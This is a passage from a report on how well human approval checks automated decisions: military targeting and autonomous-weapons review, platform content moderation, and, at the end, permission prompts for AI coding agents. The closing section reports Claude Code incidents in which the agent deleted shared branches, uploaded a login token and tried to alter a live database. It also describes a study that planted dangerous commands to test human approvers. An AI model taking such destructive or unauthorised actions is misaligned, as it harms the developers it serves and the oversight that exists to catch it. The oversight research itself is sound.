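The US and Kuwaiti militaries had apparently published no investigation findings by early December. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three aircraft only as lost to friendly fire. It is unclear from the reports what the pilot saw, whether the F-15Es answered an electronic query, or whether a controller had approved the attack. The pilot may have relied on a faulty automated identification or made the mistake without any automation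 fault.

If the later reports are right, the incident shows that having a person fire each missile is not enough to protect friendly aircraft. It leaves open whether automatic fire would have been safer, because that depends on how well the software could have identified the same three aircraft.

A US F-16 pilot also had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes Central Command's explanation, "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The finding is preliminary, but it too suggests that a Patriot was not responsible. Cunningham (2026), in *CENTCOM confirms F-16 pilot's forced ejection near Strait of Hormuz*, reports that the Pentagon will now use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". Anyone counting these incidents will have to search for both terms, then sort the cases by what fired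 and who or what chose the target.

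## Official review of autonomous weapons and human approval of targets

Armed forces can put a human check at two points. Senior officials can review an autonomous weapon and reject a bad design before anyone develops or uses it. Soldiers can also approve or reject each target while the weapon is in use. Officials may have months and can ask for more tests, while a Patriot crew may have less than ten seconds to decide. Governments publish very little about how well either check works.

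### What the US review requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". These include attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, so both Patriot shootings of 2003 would count.

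The directive classifies weapons by who or what selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy drone is one example. It can circle for up to nine hours until it detects a signal matching its library of enemy radars, and then attacks the source, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 CSIS analysis by Gregory Allen. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, like a homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets, but a person can stop it.

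Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials at each of two stages, in addition to the usual reviews. The table summarises the requirements in AGORA's online copy of the directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023).

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
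| Human judgment | The design leaves room for it | Demonstrations show that the equipment and training allow it |
| Safety | The weapon will stay within a set time and area, or else stop or ask its operator | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Realistic tests are complete and show that engineers can correct the software quickly |
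| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, mission or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though they still need ordinary testing and a legal review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. The exemption also covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or very large attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to supervised systems that defend drones. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or mines.

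Patriot and Aegis fall under the exemption for defensive systems, according to Breaking Defense, so the senior review doesn't cover the type of weapon that killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The Army's own tests kept finding mistakes like those of 2003. This weakens one justification for the exemption, which is that militaries have used such systems for decades and existing reviews are enough.

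The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The Congressional Research Service (2022) noted that the 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 version omits that exception from its waiver clause, although another paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

### Human judgment before launch

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must be broadly involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but don't have to control it manually.

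Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the nine-country experiment on identifying aircraft, worked in the Pentagon office that revised the directive. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he gives the example of a future missile for use where communications fail. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds a target with computer vision and cannot be recalled. Horowitz considers this enough human judgment, because an accountable person decided to use the weapon and existing radar-guided missiles work in much the same way.

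However, the people in this example make their decisions before the missile has identified anything, so they can't catch a misidentification. Safety depends on the earlier tests and on how tightly the commander and the software limit the time and area of the attack. The software's limit is an engineered control, and it may well protect friendly aircraft better than a hurried approval would, but only if the aircraft stay outside the area.

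Officials have often described the policy as stricter than it is. In 2021 an Army colonel who worked on defences against drones said that a person had to be in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. Allen pointed out that there was no such requirement. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe how US forces operate, but the Pentagon could change this practice without changing the directive.

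The vague wording also makes the standard hard to enforce. Human Rights Watch objects that neither version explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The US government has called the term flexible because different weapons and situations need different levels of judgment. That is reasonable, but each programme could still have a measurable standard. The directive makes a Pentagon office responsible for setting minimum reliability thresholds for autonomous functions, but the directive sets no minimum for how often operators must catch mistakes, even for weapons that rely on them to do so.

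### Has the review stopped a bad design?

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Three years later, when the directive had been in force for almost a decade, Allen wrote that no Pentagon organisation had tried to put a weapon through it.

Officials have disclosed less since the revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* quotes a senior official saying in August 2023 that the department had started the process but that the details were classified. The next month, a spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* found no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and no official denial.

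Because nobody has submitted a weapon for review, there is no way to measure how often the review catches dangerous ones. It could still prevent failures by discouraging people from proposing such weapons, and Allen took the lack of submissions as strong evidence of how demanding it was. Horowitz, however, describes it as "a simple checklist" of requirements any weapon should be able to meet. He thinks developers hold back because they wrongly believe the policy bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop.

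The colonel's mistake supports Horowitz's explanation, since the defensive systems he worked on were allowed and exempt from the senior review. This kind of deterrence does little for safety, because a misunderstanding discourages good designs as much as bad ones, and the deterrence disappears once officials explain the rules properly. For much of that decade, developers may simply have had few weapons advanced enough to need the review.

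The exemptions and waivers offer another explanation. Breaking Defense pointed out that the 2019 statement would also be true if every weapon that qualified for review had received a waiver. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher quoted there, warned that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. The exemption requires the target to be equipment, but an enemy tank usually has people inside. Paul Scharre, another analyst, noted that the revised exemption also covers networked defences whose human supervisor is elsewhere. Breaking Defense raised the concern that such a weapon could keep firing after losing contact with that supervisor.

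A military can also avoid the review by keeping a capable weapon semi-autonomous. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission on their own. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still decides whether to attack each target. That decision is a real checkpoint if the operator has the time and evidence to judge the target. But if only a rule or a software setting requires the operator's approval, a commander under pressure may want to remove it.

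The directive restricts the semi-autonomous exemption. A weapon with an intended autonomous mode can't use it, and commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside its permitted role. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks but not "all tanks of this model", because a general class of targets doesn't count as a specific target group. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for the individual tanks under the original approval.

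Human Rights Watch is right that these exceptions give the Pentagon a lot of discretion. That doesn't prove officials have abused them, and outsiders can't easily check, because the Pentagon is supposed to document each exemption but doesn't routinely publish the decisions.

The 2023 revision also made approval easier to seek. It added a flow chart for deciding which weapons need the review and a working group to advise developers. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". Scharre agreed that it supplied a workable procedure, and Horowitz wants the policy to help the military adopt autonomy responsibly and faster. That the revision eases the path to approval is the best-supported account of what it does, because people who disagree about autonomous weapons read it the same way.

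Even with an easier route to approval, reviewers might reject many weapons or send them back for redesign. To find out, outsiders would need to know how many weapons officials submitted, how many reviewers rejected or sent back, and whether the approved ones later failed. The Pentagon could also test reviewers by giving them the file for a fictional weapon with a known flaw, such as a tendency to classify friendly aircraft as missiles. This would show whether they question the design's assumptions, which reviewers of the 737 MAX failed to do.

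### The legal duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. States must do this when they study, develop, acquire or adopt the weapon. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews.

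In a legal review, lawyers assess whether forces can use a weapon lawfully, for example by directing it at military targets and not at civilians. That depends partly on the weapon's accuracy, so they need realistic test results. But a weapon can be lawful and still make dangerous mistakes, as Patriot did. Each government reviews its own weapons and the treaty doesn't require it to publish the result, so other countries usually can't check the reasoning.

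### Approving targets that software suggests

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, so it may not apply to software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should treat the chain of software leading to an attack as a weapon system itself. Otherwise, a missile could pass every test and still hit the wrong building because a separate program recommended that building.

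Such software can greatly increase the number of targets a person approves. *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Manson, 2024), a Bloomberg report on the US military's Maven system, describes an operator who could sign off on 80 targets an hour with the software and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. In the same report, an Army officer said that soldiers correctly recognised a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, so a person could add a lot by checking the software's suggestions. The report doesn't include how many wrong suggestions operators rejected at the faster speed.

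The most detailed allegations about target approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. They described a system called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

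According to the officers, the military approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding it about 90% accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were not militants. Checking that a target is a man would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a civilian man. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per person would take one analyst about 206 hours. At half an hour per person, it would take 100 analysts about 23 eight-hour days, so a much more careful check would have been slow but possible.

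The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement published by the Guardian. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it met the legal requirements.

The officers described what they did, while the military mostly described its rules, so both accounts of the approval step could be accurate. Hospital rules similarly required double checks that nurses rarely performed independently. Similar firsthand accounts from six people are significant evidence of what happened in some units, but the six were anonymous and may not have been typical. Approval logs could show how long analysts spent and how many names they rejected, but neither side's account included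 them.

Biesecker, Mednick and Burke (2025), in *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war*, an Associated Press investigation, report a case in which a person did catch an error. An Israeli intelligence officer said the system had treated a list of about 1,000 high school students sitting an exam as evidence against people who might be militants. He noticed the mistake by looking at the underlying document. An analyst who had 20 seconds and saw only a score would have had little chance of noticing it.

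Evidence from the 2026 war in Iran is thinner. NOTUS says the AI model Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 US attacks in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Each approval could have taken longer than that, since many teams can work at once. If 50 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per attack. Planners may also have prepared some of the targets long before the war.

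Early in that war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its data labelled as a military facility. NOTUS attributes the error to reportedly outdated data and doesn't establish that AI selected the school. The case still shows a weakness in human approval, because a reviewer who relies on the same database as the software will see the same wrong label. An independent check would need newer evidence, such as recent images of the building.

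Armed forces could test target approval without revealing how they gather intelligence. They could add known civilians and protected buildings to a training queue of proposed targets, have analysts review it at wartime speed, and publish only the share of these additions that analysts caught and the share of valid targets they wrongly rejected. Mistakes in real strikes are much harder to count. Investigators may be unable to reach the site or agree on who was there, and the military holds the records of what the reviewer saw.

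It can be difficult to establish even whether a human reviewer was present, because the damage from an attack doesn't show who or what selected the target. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, in Libya, and some analysts concluded that the drone had attacked without human control. Its manufacturer disputed this and says an operator is meant to carry out precision strikes.

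### Changes in Washington and Geneva

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No update appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. Lawmakers may know more, because US law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change.

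Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rushed update would weaken testing. Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons and from AI targeting recommendations. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into harming an ally's forces or civilians so that the ally would restrict US use of its bases. Horowitz was less concerned and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

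Congress has also sought more information about how the Pentagon uses the directive. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon must report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. A law for the 2026 fiscal year also requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements, giving the reason and expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring another notice when a waiver lasts longer than expected, so that an emergency exception doesn't become permanent unnoticed.

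Congressional committees proposed further rules in their drafts of the 2027 defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would write the senior review into law and define human judgment more precisely. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. The House draft is less specific, but would require procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends an attack. As of July 2026, neither draft was law, and the Senate draft did not address the existing waiver.

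The Senate draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The database could give the military some of the evidence that aviation gets from incident reports, especially if it also recorded how often forces used each weapon. But the draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions. Liang reports that the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

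International talks have moved more slowly. Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and began the next year. By early 2023 more than 70 countries wanted a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch, while the United States preferred voluntary commitments. Many of the treaty's supporters want to ban weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control". The US government opposes that phrase, which Horowitz says implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

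On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They gave experts two years to draft a text but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The convention they met under works by consensus, so either country could block a treaty.

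## Extra human review in content moderation

Social media companies make far more decisions than armed forces and publish more about the results. In 2022, Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take about 104,000 people working eight-hour shifts, so platforms have to choose which decisions a person checks.

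### From detection to appeal

Software checks new posts against the platform's rules, and users report others. If a post clearly breaks a rule, the software can remove it or cover it with a warning screen. It sends less certain cases to a queue for human reviewers, who see the most serious and fastest-spreading posts first. The person who posted can usually appeal. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, of the posts the company removes for breaking its rules, software finds the vast majority before anyone reports them.

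Moderators can remove a post that breaks no rule or leave up one that does. A reviewer who sees only the posts that software flags for removal can prevent wrongful removals but can't find harmful posts that the software missed. If flagged posts stay visible while they wait for review, the check also leaves harmful ones up longer. People see a post mostly while it is new, so removing a harmful post a week later prevents little of the harm.

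### Cross-check

Meta began the programme now called cross-check in 2013 to reduce mistaken removals of posts from important accounts. Staff kept lists of politicians, journalists, human rights defenders, large advertisers and others. Until September 2020, most employees could add names to these lists. By October 2021, the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages.

The Wall Street Journal revealed in September 2021 how much protection these accounts received, using documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice, having created the board to review its moderation. The board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, gives the most detailed account of how the extra review worked.

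When software or a moderator flagged a post from a listed account, the post stayed up and went to a regional team. If that team found a violation, the more specialised Early Response Team reviewed it. Difficult cases could then go to legal, policy and communications staff, and finally to senior executives. A post could go through five reviews, including the one that first flagged it. It was removed only if every reviewer found a violation, because a single finding of no violation ended the process.

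This arrangement reduces wrongful removals but leaves up more harmful posts. Suppose each reviewer correctly judges 90% of the posts that break the rules and 90% of those that don't, and reviewers make their errors independently.

| Who decides on a flagged post | Acceptable posts removed | Violating posts left up |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, who must both choose removal | 1% | 19% |
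| A majority of three reviewers | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Meta told the Board that it generally considered preventing mistaken removals of these posts more important than limiting views of those that broke its rules, because of "the perception of censorship".

The delays made this trade-off worse. Meta's target for the regional team was 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation. A final decision on a listed account's post took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days.

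At least one serious post waited a long time for review, although Meta said the posts with long waits were those it had ranked as less serious. In a case first reported by the Wall Street Journal, the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without their consent. The video stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views across Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed a backlog. It removed the post but did not disable the account, although it told the Board that disabling the account was the normal penalty.

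In 2021 Meta added a second form of cross-check for posts from any account. Software ranked flagged posts by factors such as the chance of a mistake and the likely audience, and reviewers checked them if they had time after dealing with the listed accounts. If nobody reached a post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision. Reviewers cleared about 80% of the posts they reached in early 2022, and about 70% that spring. Many of the posts nobody reached were probably acceptable too, though perhaps a smaller share, since reviewers were supposed to see the most likely mistakes first.

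Because there were too few reviewers, harmful posts from listed accounts stayed up while they waited for review, and acceptable posts from everyone else came down without anyone checking them. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but supplied 42% of the posts that went through the guaranteed review.

Meta judged cross-check by its overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that reviewers cleared. For listed accounts, this rate ranged from 30% to 90% over about a year. If the reviewers were usually right, they prevented many wrongful removals. But a high overturn rate doesn't show good judgement, since a reviewer who cleared every post unread would score 100%. The Board found no sign that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Meta could have compared their accuracy with seeded tests that included both violating and acceptable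 posts.

### What Meta changed after 2022

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta accepted 11 in full and 15 in part, said it would assess one, and refused five. It agreed to stop running the programme with a backlog. It also agreed not to leave the most severe posts up during review, which it said it already avoided in extreme cases. In one of the refusals, Meta said it had no plans to share how many views violating posts gathered while they waited for extra review, a figure that matters a lot for judging the reform.

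The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* (2023) says that Meta cleared the backlog for listed accounts. For nine in ten of the reviews it opened in early 2023, Meta took 96% less time to reach and carry out a decision than it had in late 2022. The figure leaves out the remaining tenth, which may include the longest waits. Meta also shortened by 55% a separate list of accounts that were automatically exempt from particular rules. These improvements don't show whether reviewers made better decisions.

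Capacity became a problem again when Meta expanded the programme in late 2024. Meta moved regional staff to the final layer of review and reported that they no longer had time to look regularly for people who deserved a place on the lists. The Board had particularly wanted Meta to find journalists and activists in countries where the company had few staff.

Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2025) describes a different way to expand human review. With the Board's encouragement, Meta invested more in a system that sends a post to several reviewers and follows the majority. As the table shows, using the majority decision of three reviewers can reduce both types of error. If the third reviewer sees a post only when the first two disagree, each post in that example needs about 2.2 reviews on average. The benefit will be smaller if reviewers share the same training and misread the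 same slang.

### YouTube with fewer reviewers

In March 2020, the pandemic led YouTube to send many reviewers home, which came close to a test of removing human review. The company's software normally sends suspect videos to reviewers, who each quarter find that millions of them break no rule. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could have limited removals to what the remaining staff could check, but instead let software remove more videos without review. It accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety in particular, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

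The total number of removals comes from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, the number of appeals comes from MyJoyOnline, and the latest number of reinstatements comes from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The other figures are calculated from these and from YouTube's own reinstatement rates.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
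|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Reinstated as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

People appealed about the same share of removals as before, but won twice as often. This is good evidence that removals became less accurate. It also suggests that reviewers had been preventing many mistakes, since YouTube's staff reversed these decisions once they looked at the videos.

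It is harder to say how much of the change came from losing the reviewers. YouTube also set its software to remove a wider range of videos, which would have increased mistakes even with a full staff. What people uploaded may also have changed during lockdowns, and the first quarter included some weeks of reduced staffing. The figures also don't show how many harmful videos the software removed that reviewers would have missed or reached too late, which was the benefit YouTube hoped for.

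To limit the damage, YouTube put more staff on appeals and mostly stopped giving penalty "strikes" for videos that no person had reviewed. Both measures are sensible when automation has to act first. Withholding strikes may also have hidden some mistakes, because a creator who faces no penalty has less reason to appeal.

### Why reversals are not an error rate

YouTube judged that half of the appealed removals that spring were mistakes. This doesn't mean that half of all its removals were mistakes, because people whose videos broke no rule were probably more likely to appeal.

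Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. If 20% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 2% of the others do, the platform gets 20 justified appeals and 18 unjustified ones. A perfect appeals team would reverse 53% of the appealed decisions, even though only 10% of the removals were mistakes. If both groups were equally likely to appeal, the same team would reverse only 10%.

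By contrast, the share of all removals that a platform reverses understates its error rate. YouTube reinstated 1.4% of the videos it removed, but more than 97% of removals were never appealed. Some of the creators who didn't appeal had no case, while others may have given up, missed the notice or not known that they could appeal. The true error rate was probably well above 1.4% and well below 50%, a range too wide to be very useful.

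Reversals can even disappear while mistakes continue, so a lack of successful appeals does not show that moderation is accurate. Instagram, which was also short of reviewers, had about 8,100 appeals over alleged terrorist content in the first quarter of 2020 and none in the second, according to the digital rights group EFF (2020). It still removed more than 380,000 such posts in the second quarter.

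To estimate how often it removes posts wrongly, a platform needs to have skilled reviewers rejudge a random sample of its removals without seeing the first decision. It also needs a sample of the posts it left up to estimate how often it misses posts it should have removed.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, requires human involvement in appeals. Users have at least six months to complain about a removal or an account suspension, and people who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, not solely by automated means.

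An advantage of the rule over cross-check is that a post can come down straight away and a person can correct the decision afterwards. But an acceptable post may be missing during the hours when most people would have seen it. The check also depends on someone complaining, and few people seem to do so, judging by the YouTube figures.

The law doesn't set a minimum time for each complaint or require the reviewer to reach a view before seeing the software's. A platform could have a language model recommend an answer and write the reasons, leaving a member of staff to click "agree". Experiments on automation bias suggest that many reviewers would follow a wrong recommendation. Proper review takes a lot of staff time, however. At one minute each, a million complaints would take about 16,700 hours, or more than 2,000 eight-hour shifts.

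The Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, how often they reverse a decision and the median time they take. These figures help to spot a sudden change on one platform, as at YouTube, but they are a poor way to rank platforms. A company with an easy appeal button will attract more weak complaints than one that hides the button, so it may reverse a smaller share of appealed decisions even if it makes the same mistakes.

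Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, but the platform doesn't have to accept its decision. The body's cases are an even more selective group, since they come from people who disagreed with the platform twice and knew where to go next. The body may also find for the user by default if the platform doesn't supply the disputed post, and such a result reflects the platform's cooperation more than its moderators' accuracy. A high reversal rate at one of these bodies is therefore a reason to examine a platform's appeals process, but it can't be used to estimate how many of the platform's ordinary decisions are wrong.

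Access to appeals improved for some cross-checked posts. In mid-2022, users could not appeal about a third of the content in the cross-check system to the Oversight Board. Meta promised to allow more of these appeals in the EU, the United Kingdom and India by the end of 2023, and said it was building a version for other countries.

### Meta's cut in automated enforcement

In January 2025 Meta tried to reduce wrongful removals by limiting its automated scanning. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, as saying that scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes". Automated systems would concentrate on serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and Meta would rely more on user reports before acting on less serious ones.

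Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved. By the next quarter, the company reported a reduction of more than 75% on a weekly basis. As Social Media Today pointed out, a platform that enforces its rules less will make fewer mistakes even if its judgement is no better. Removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in early 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and removals for bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Meta had also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, so part of the fall in hateful conduct removals came from posts that no longer broke them.

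Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better measure because it doesn't improve simply when the number of removals falls. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported global precision for the first time, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also expressed these errors as less than 0.1% of everything people posted, a much smaller percentage that would still allow up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts.

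Precision doesn't measure how many harmful posts a platform misses, so a company could reach 99% by removing only the most obvious violations. Meta tracks missed posts through prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to violating content. After the change, prevalence was stable for most kinds of content, but not for violent and graphic posts on Facebook.

| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
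|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new reviewer training and procedures, which affected how staff labelled samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The first rise, reported in Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025), is the clearest evidence of a trade-off, because Meta linked it partly to the effort to make fewer mistakes. The figure has roughly tripled since the end of 2024, but people may not be seeing three times as much violence, because Meta changed how its reviewers labelled samples. Meta also said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI would help with the measurement in later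 reports.

The labelling change also shows how uncertain human judgement is in this work. Meta said that measured nudity on Instagram rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, because the people labelling posts had better training and procedures, not because users were seeing more of it. A decision that Meta counts as correct is one that reviewers with a particular training agreed with.

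Automated enforcement still failed suddenly at times. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals. Quarterly averages can hide such an episode, and the people affected had to rely on appeals.

### Replacing human reviewers with AI

Meta has since begun to give much of the reviewers' work to large language models. These can use more context than the older software, which mostly sorted posts into categories and often handled satire or new slang poorly. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), Meta promised to let a model enforce rules only after it had consistently beaten existing methods in tests. People would still write the rules, check performance and make the most consequential decisions, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. The EU rule is broader than that commitment because it also covers appeals over a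 single post.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported in June that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review. The title gives the target as 90% of staff, but The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, gives it as more than 90% of review requests for some types of content by the end of the year. These targets differ because a company can automate nearly all the easy requests and still need much of its staff for the hard ones.

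In Meta's tests, one system found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If those results hold in ordinary use, that system reduces both kinds of error, which neither cross-check nor the 2025 cutback did. Across content types, Meta says its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations.

The average improvement is modest, and Meta hasn't published the human error rate used as the baseline. If people made 10 mistakes per 100 decisions, the models would make 8.7. The average could also improve while accuracy falls for some users. For example, the models would still average 8.7 if they made 8 mistakes per 100 in the languages that account for 90% of decisions and 15 per 100 in the rest, where people had made 10.

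Some employees describe that kind of problem. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises Guardian interviews in which staff said that the systems misread nuance, especially outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the Guardian's report of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people. Employees facing layoffs have reason to be critical, and Meta has reason to be optimistic about a change that the Financial Times expects to save it billions of dollars a year.

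Meta's newest overall figures, in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), put precision in the first half of 2026 at about 91% on Facebook, roughly level with the previous autumn, and 92% on Instagram, probably an improvement. Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. These figures cover the period before the Guardian's report in November, and they are global averages, so they can't rule out worse results in particular languages.

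Cutting reviewers also makes the models harder to check. The Decoder reports that Meta trained its models on past human decisions, and YouTube said in 2020 that human review was necessary to train and correct its software. If one of Meta's models learned from past decisions to misread a dialect, another model with the same training would probably make the same mistake. Meta needs enough people who know each language to judge a random sample independently, even if AI handles almost all the routine work.

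In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Oversight Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the possible benefits but urged the company to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. The most useful results would include both error rates for people and models judging the same posts in each language, and how often appeals staff corrected planted mistakes.

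## Human approval of AI coding agents

Meta is handing AI much of the work of its human reviewers, and makers of coding agents have begun to do the same. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that carries out programming tasks. To fix a bug, for example, it reads the relevant files, edits them, runs commands to test the result, and tries again if the test fails. Some of these commands can do serious damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents in which Claude Code misread an instruction and deleted shared code branches, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computer cluster, and tried to alter a live database.

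People usually check an agent at two points. A permission prompt shows the developer a command and waits for approval before the agent runs it. In code review, another developer reads a finished set of changes, called a pull request, before they become part of the main version of the software. Developers can usually reverse a bad code change, though perhaps only after it has caused an outage. A command that wipes a database may be impossible to undo, so the developer has to catch it at the permission prompt.

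### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested the permission prompt in a study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

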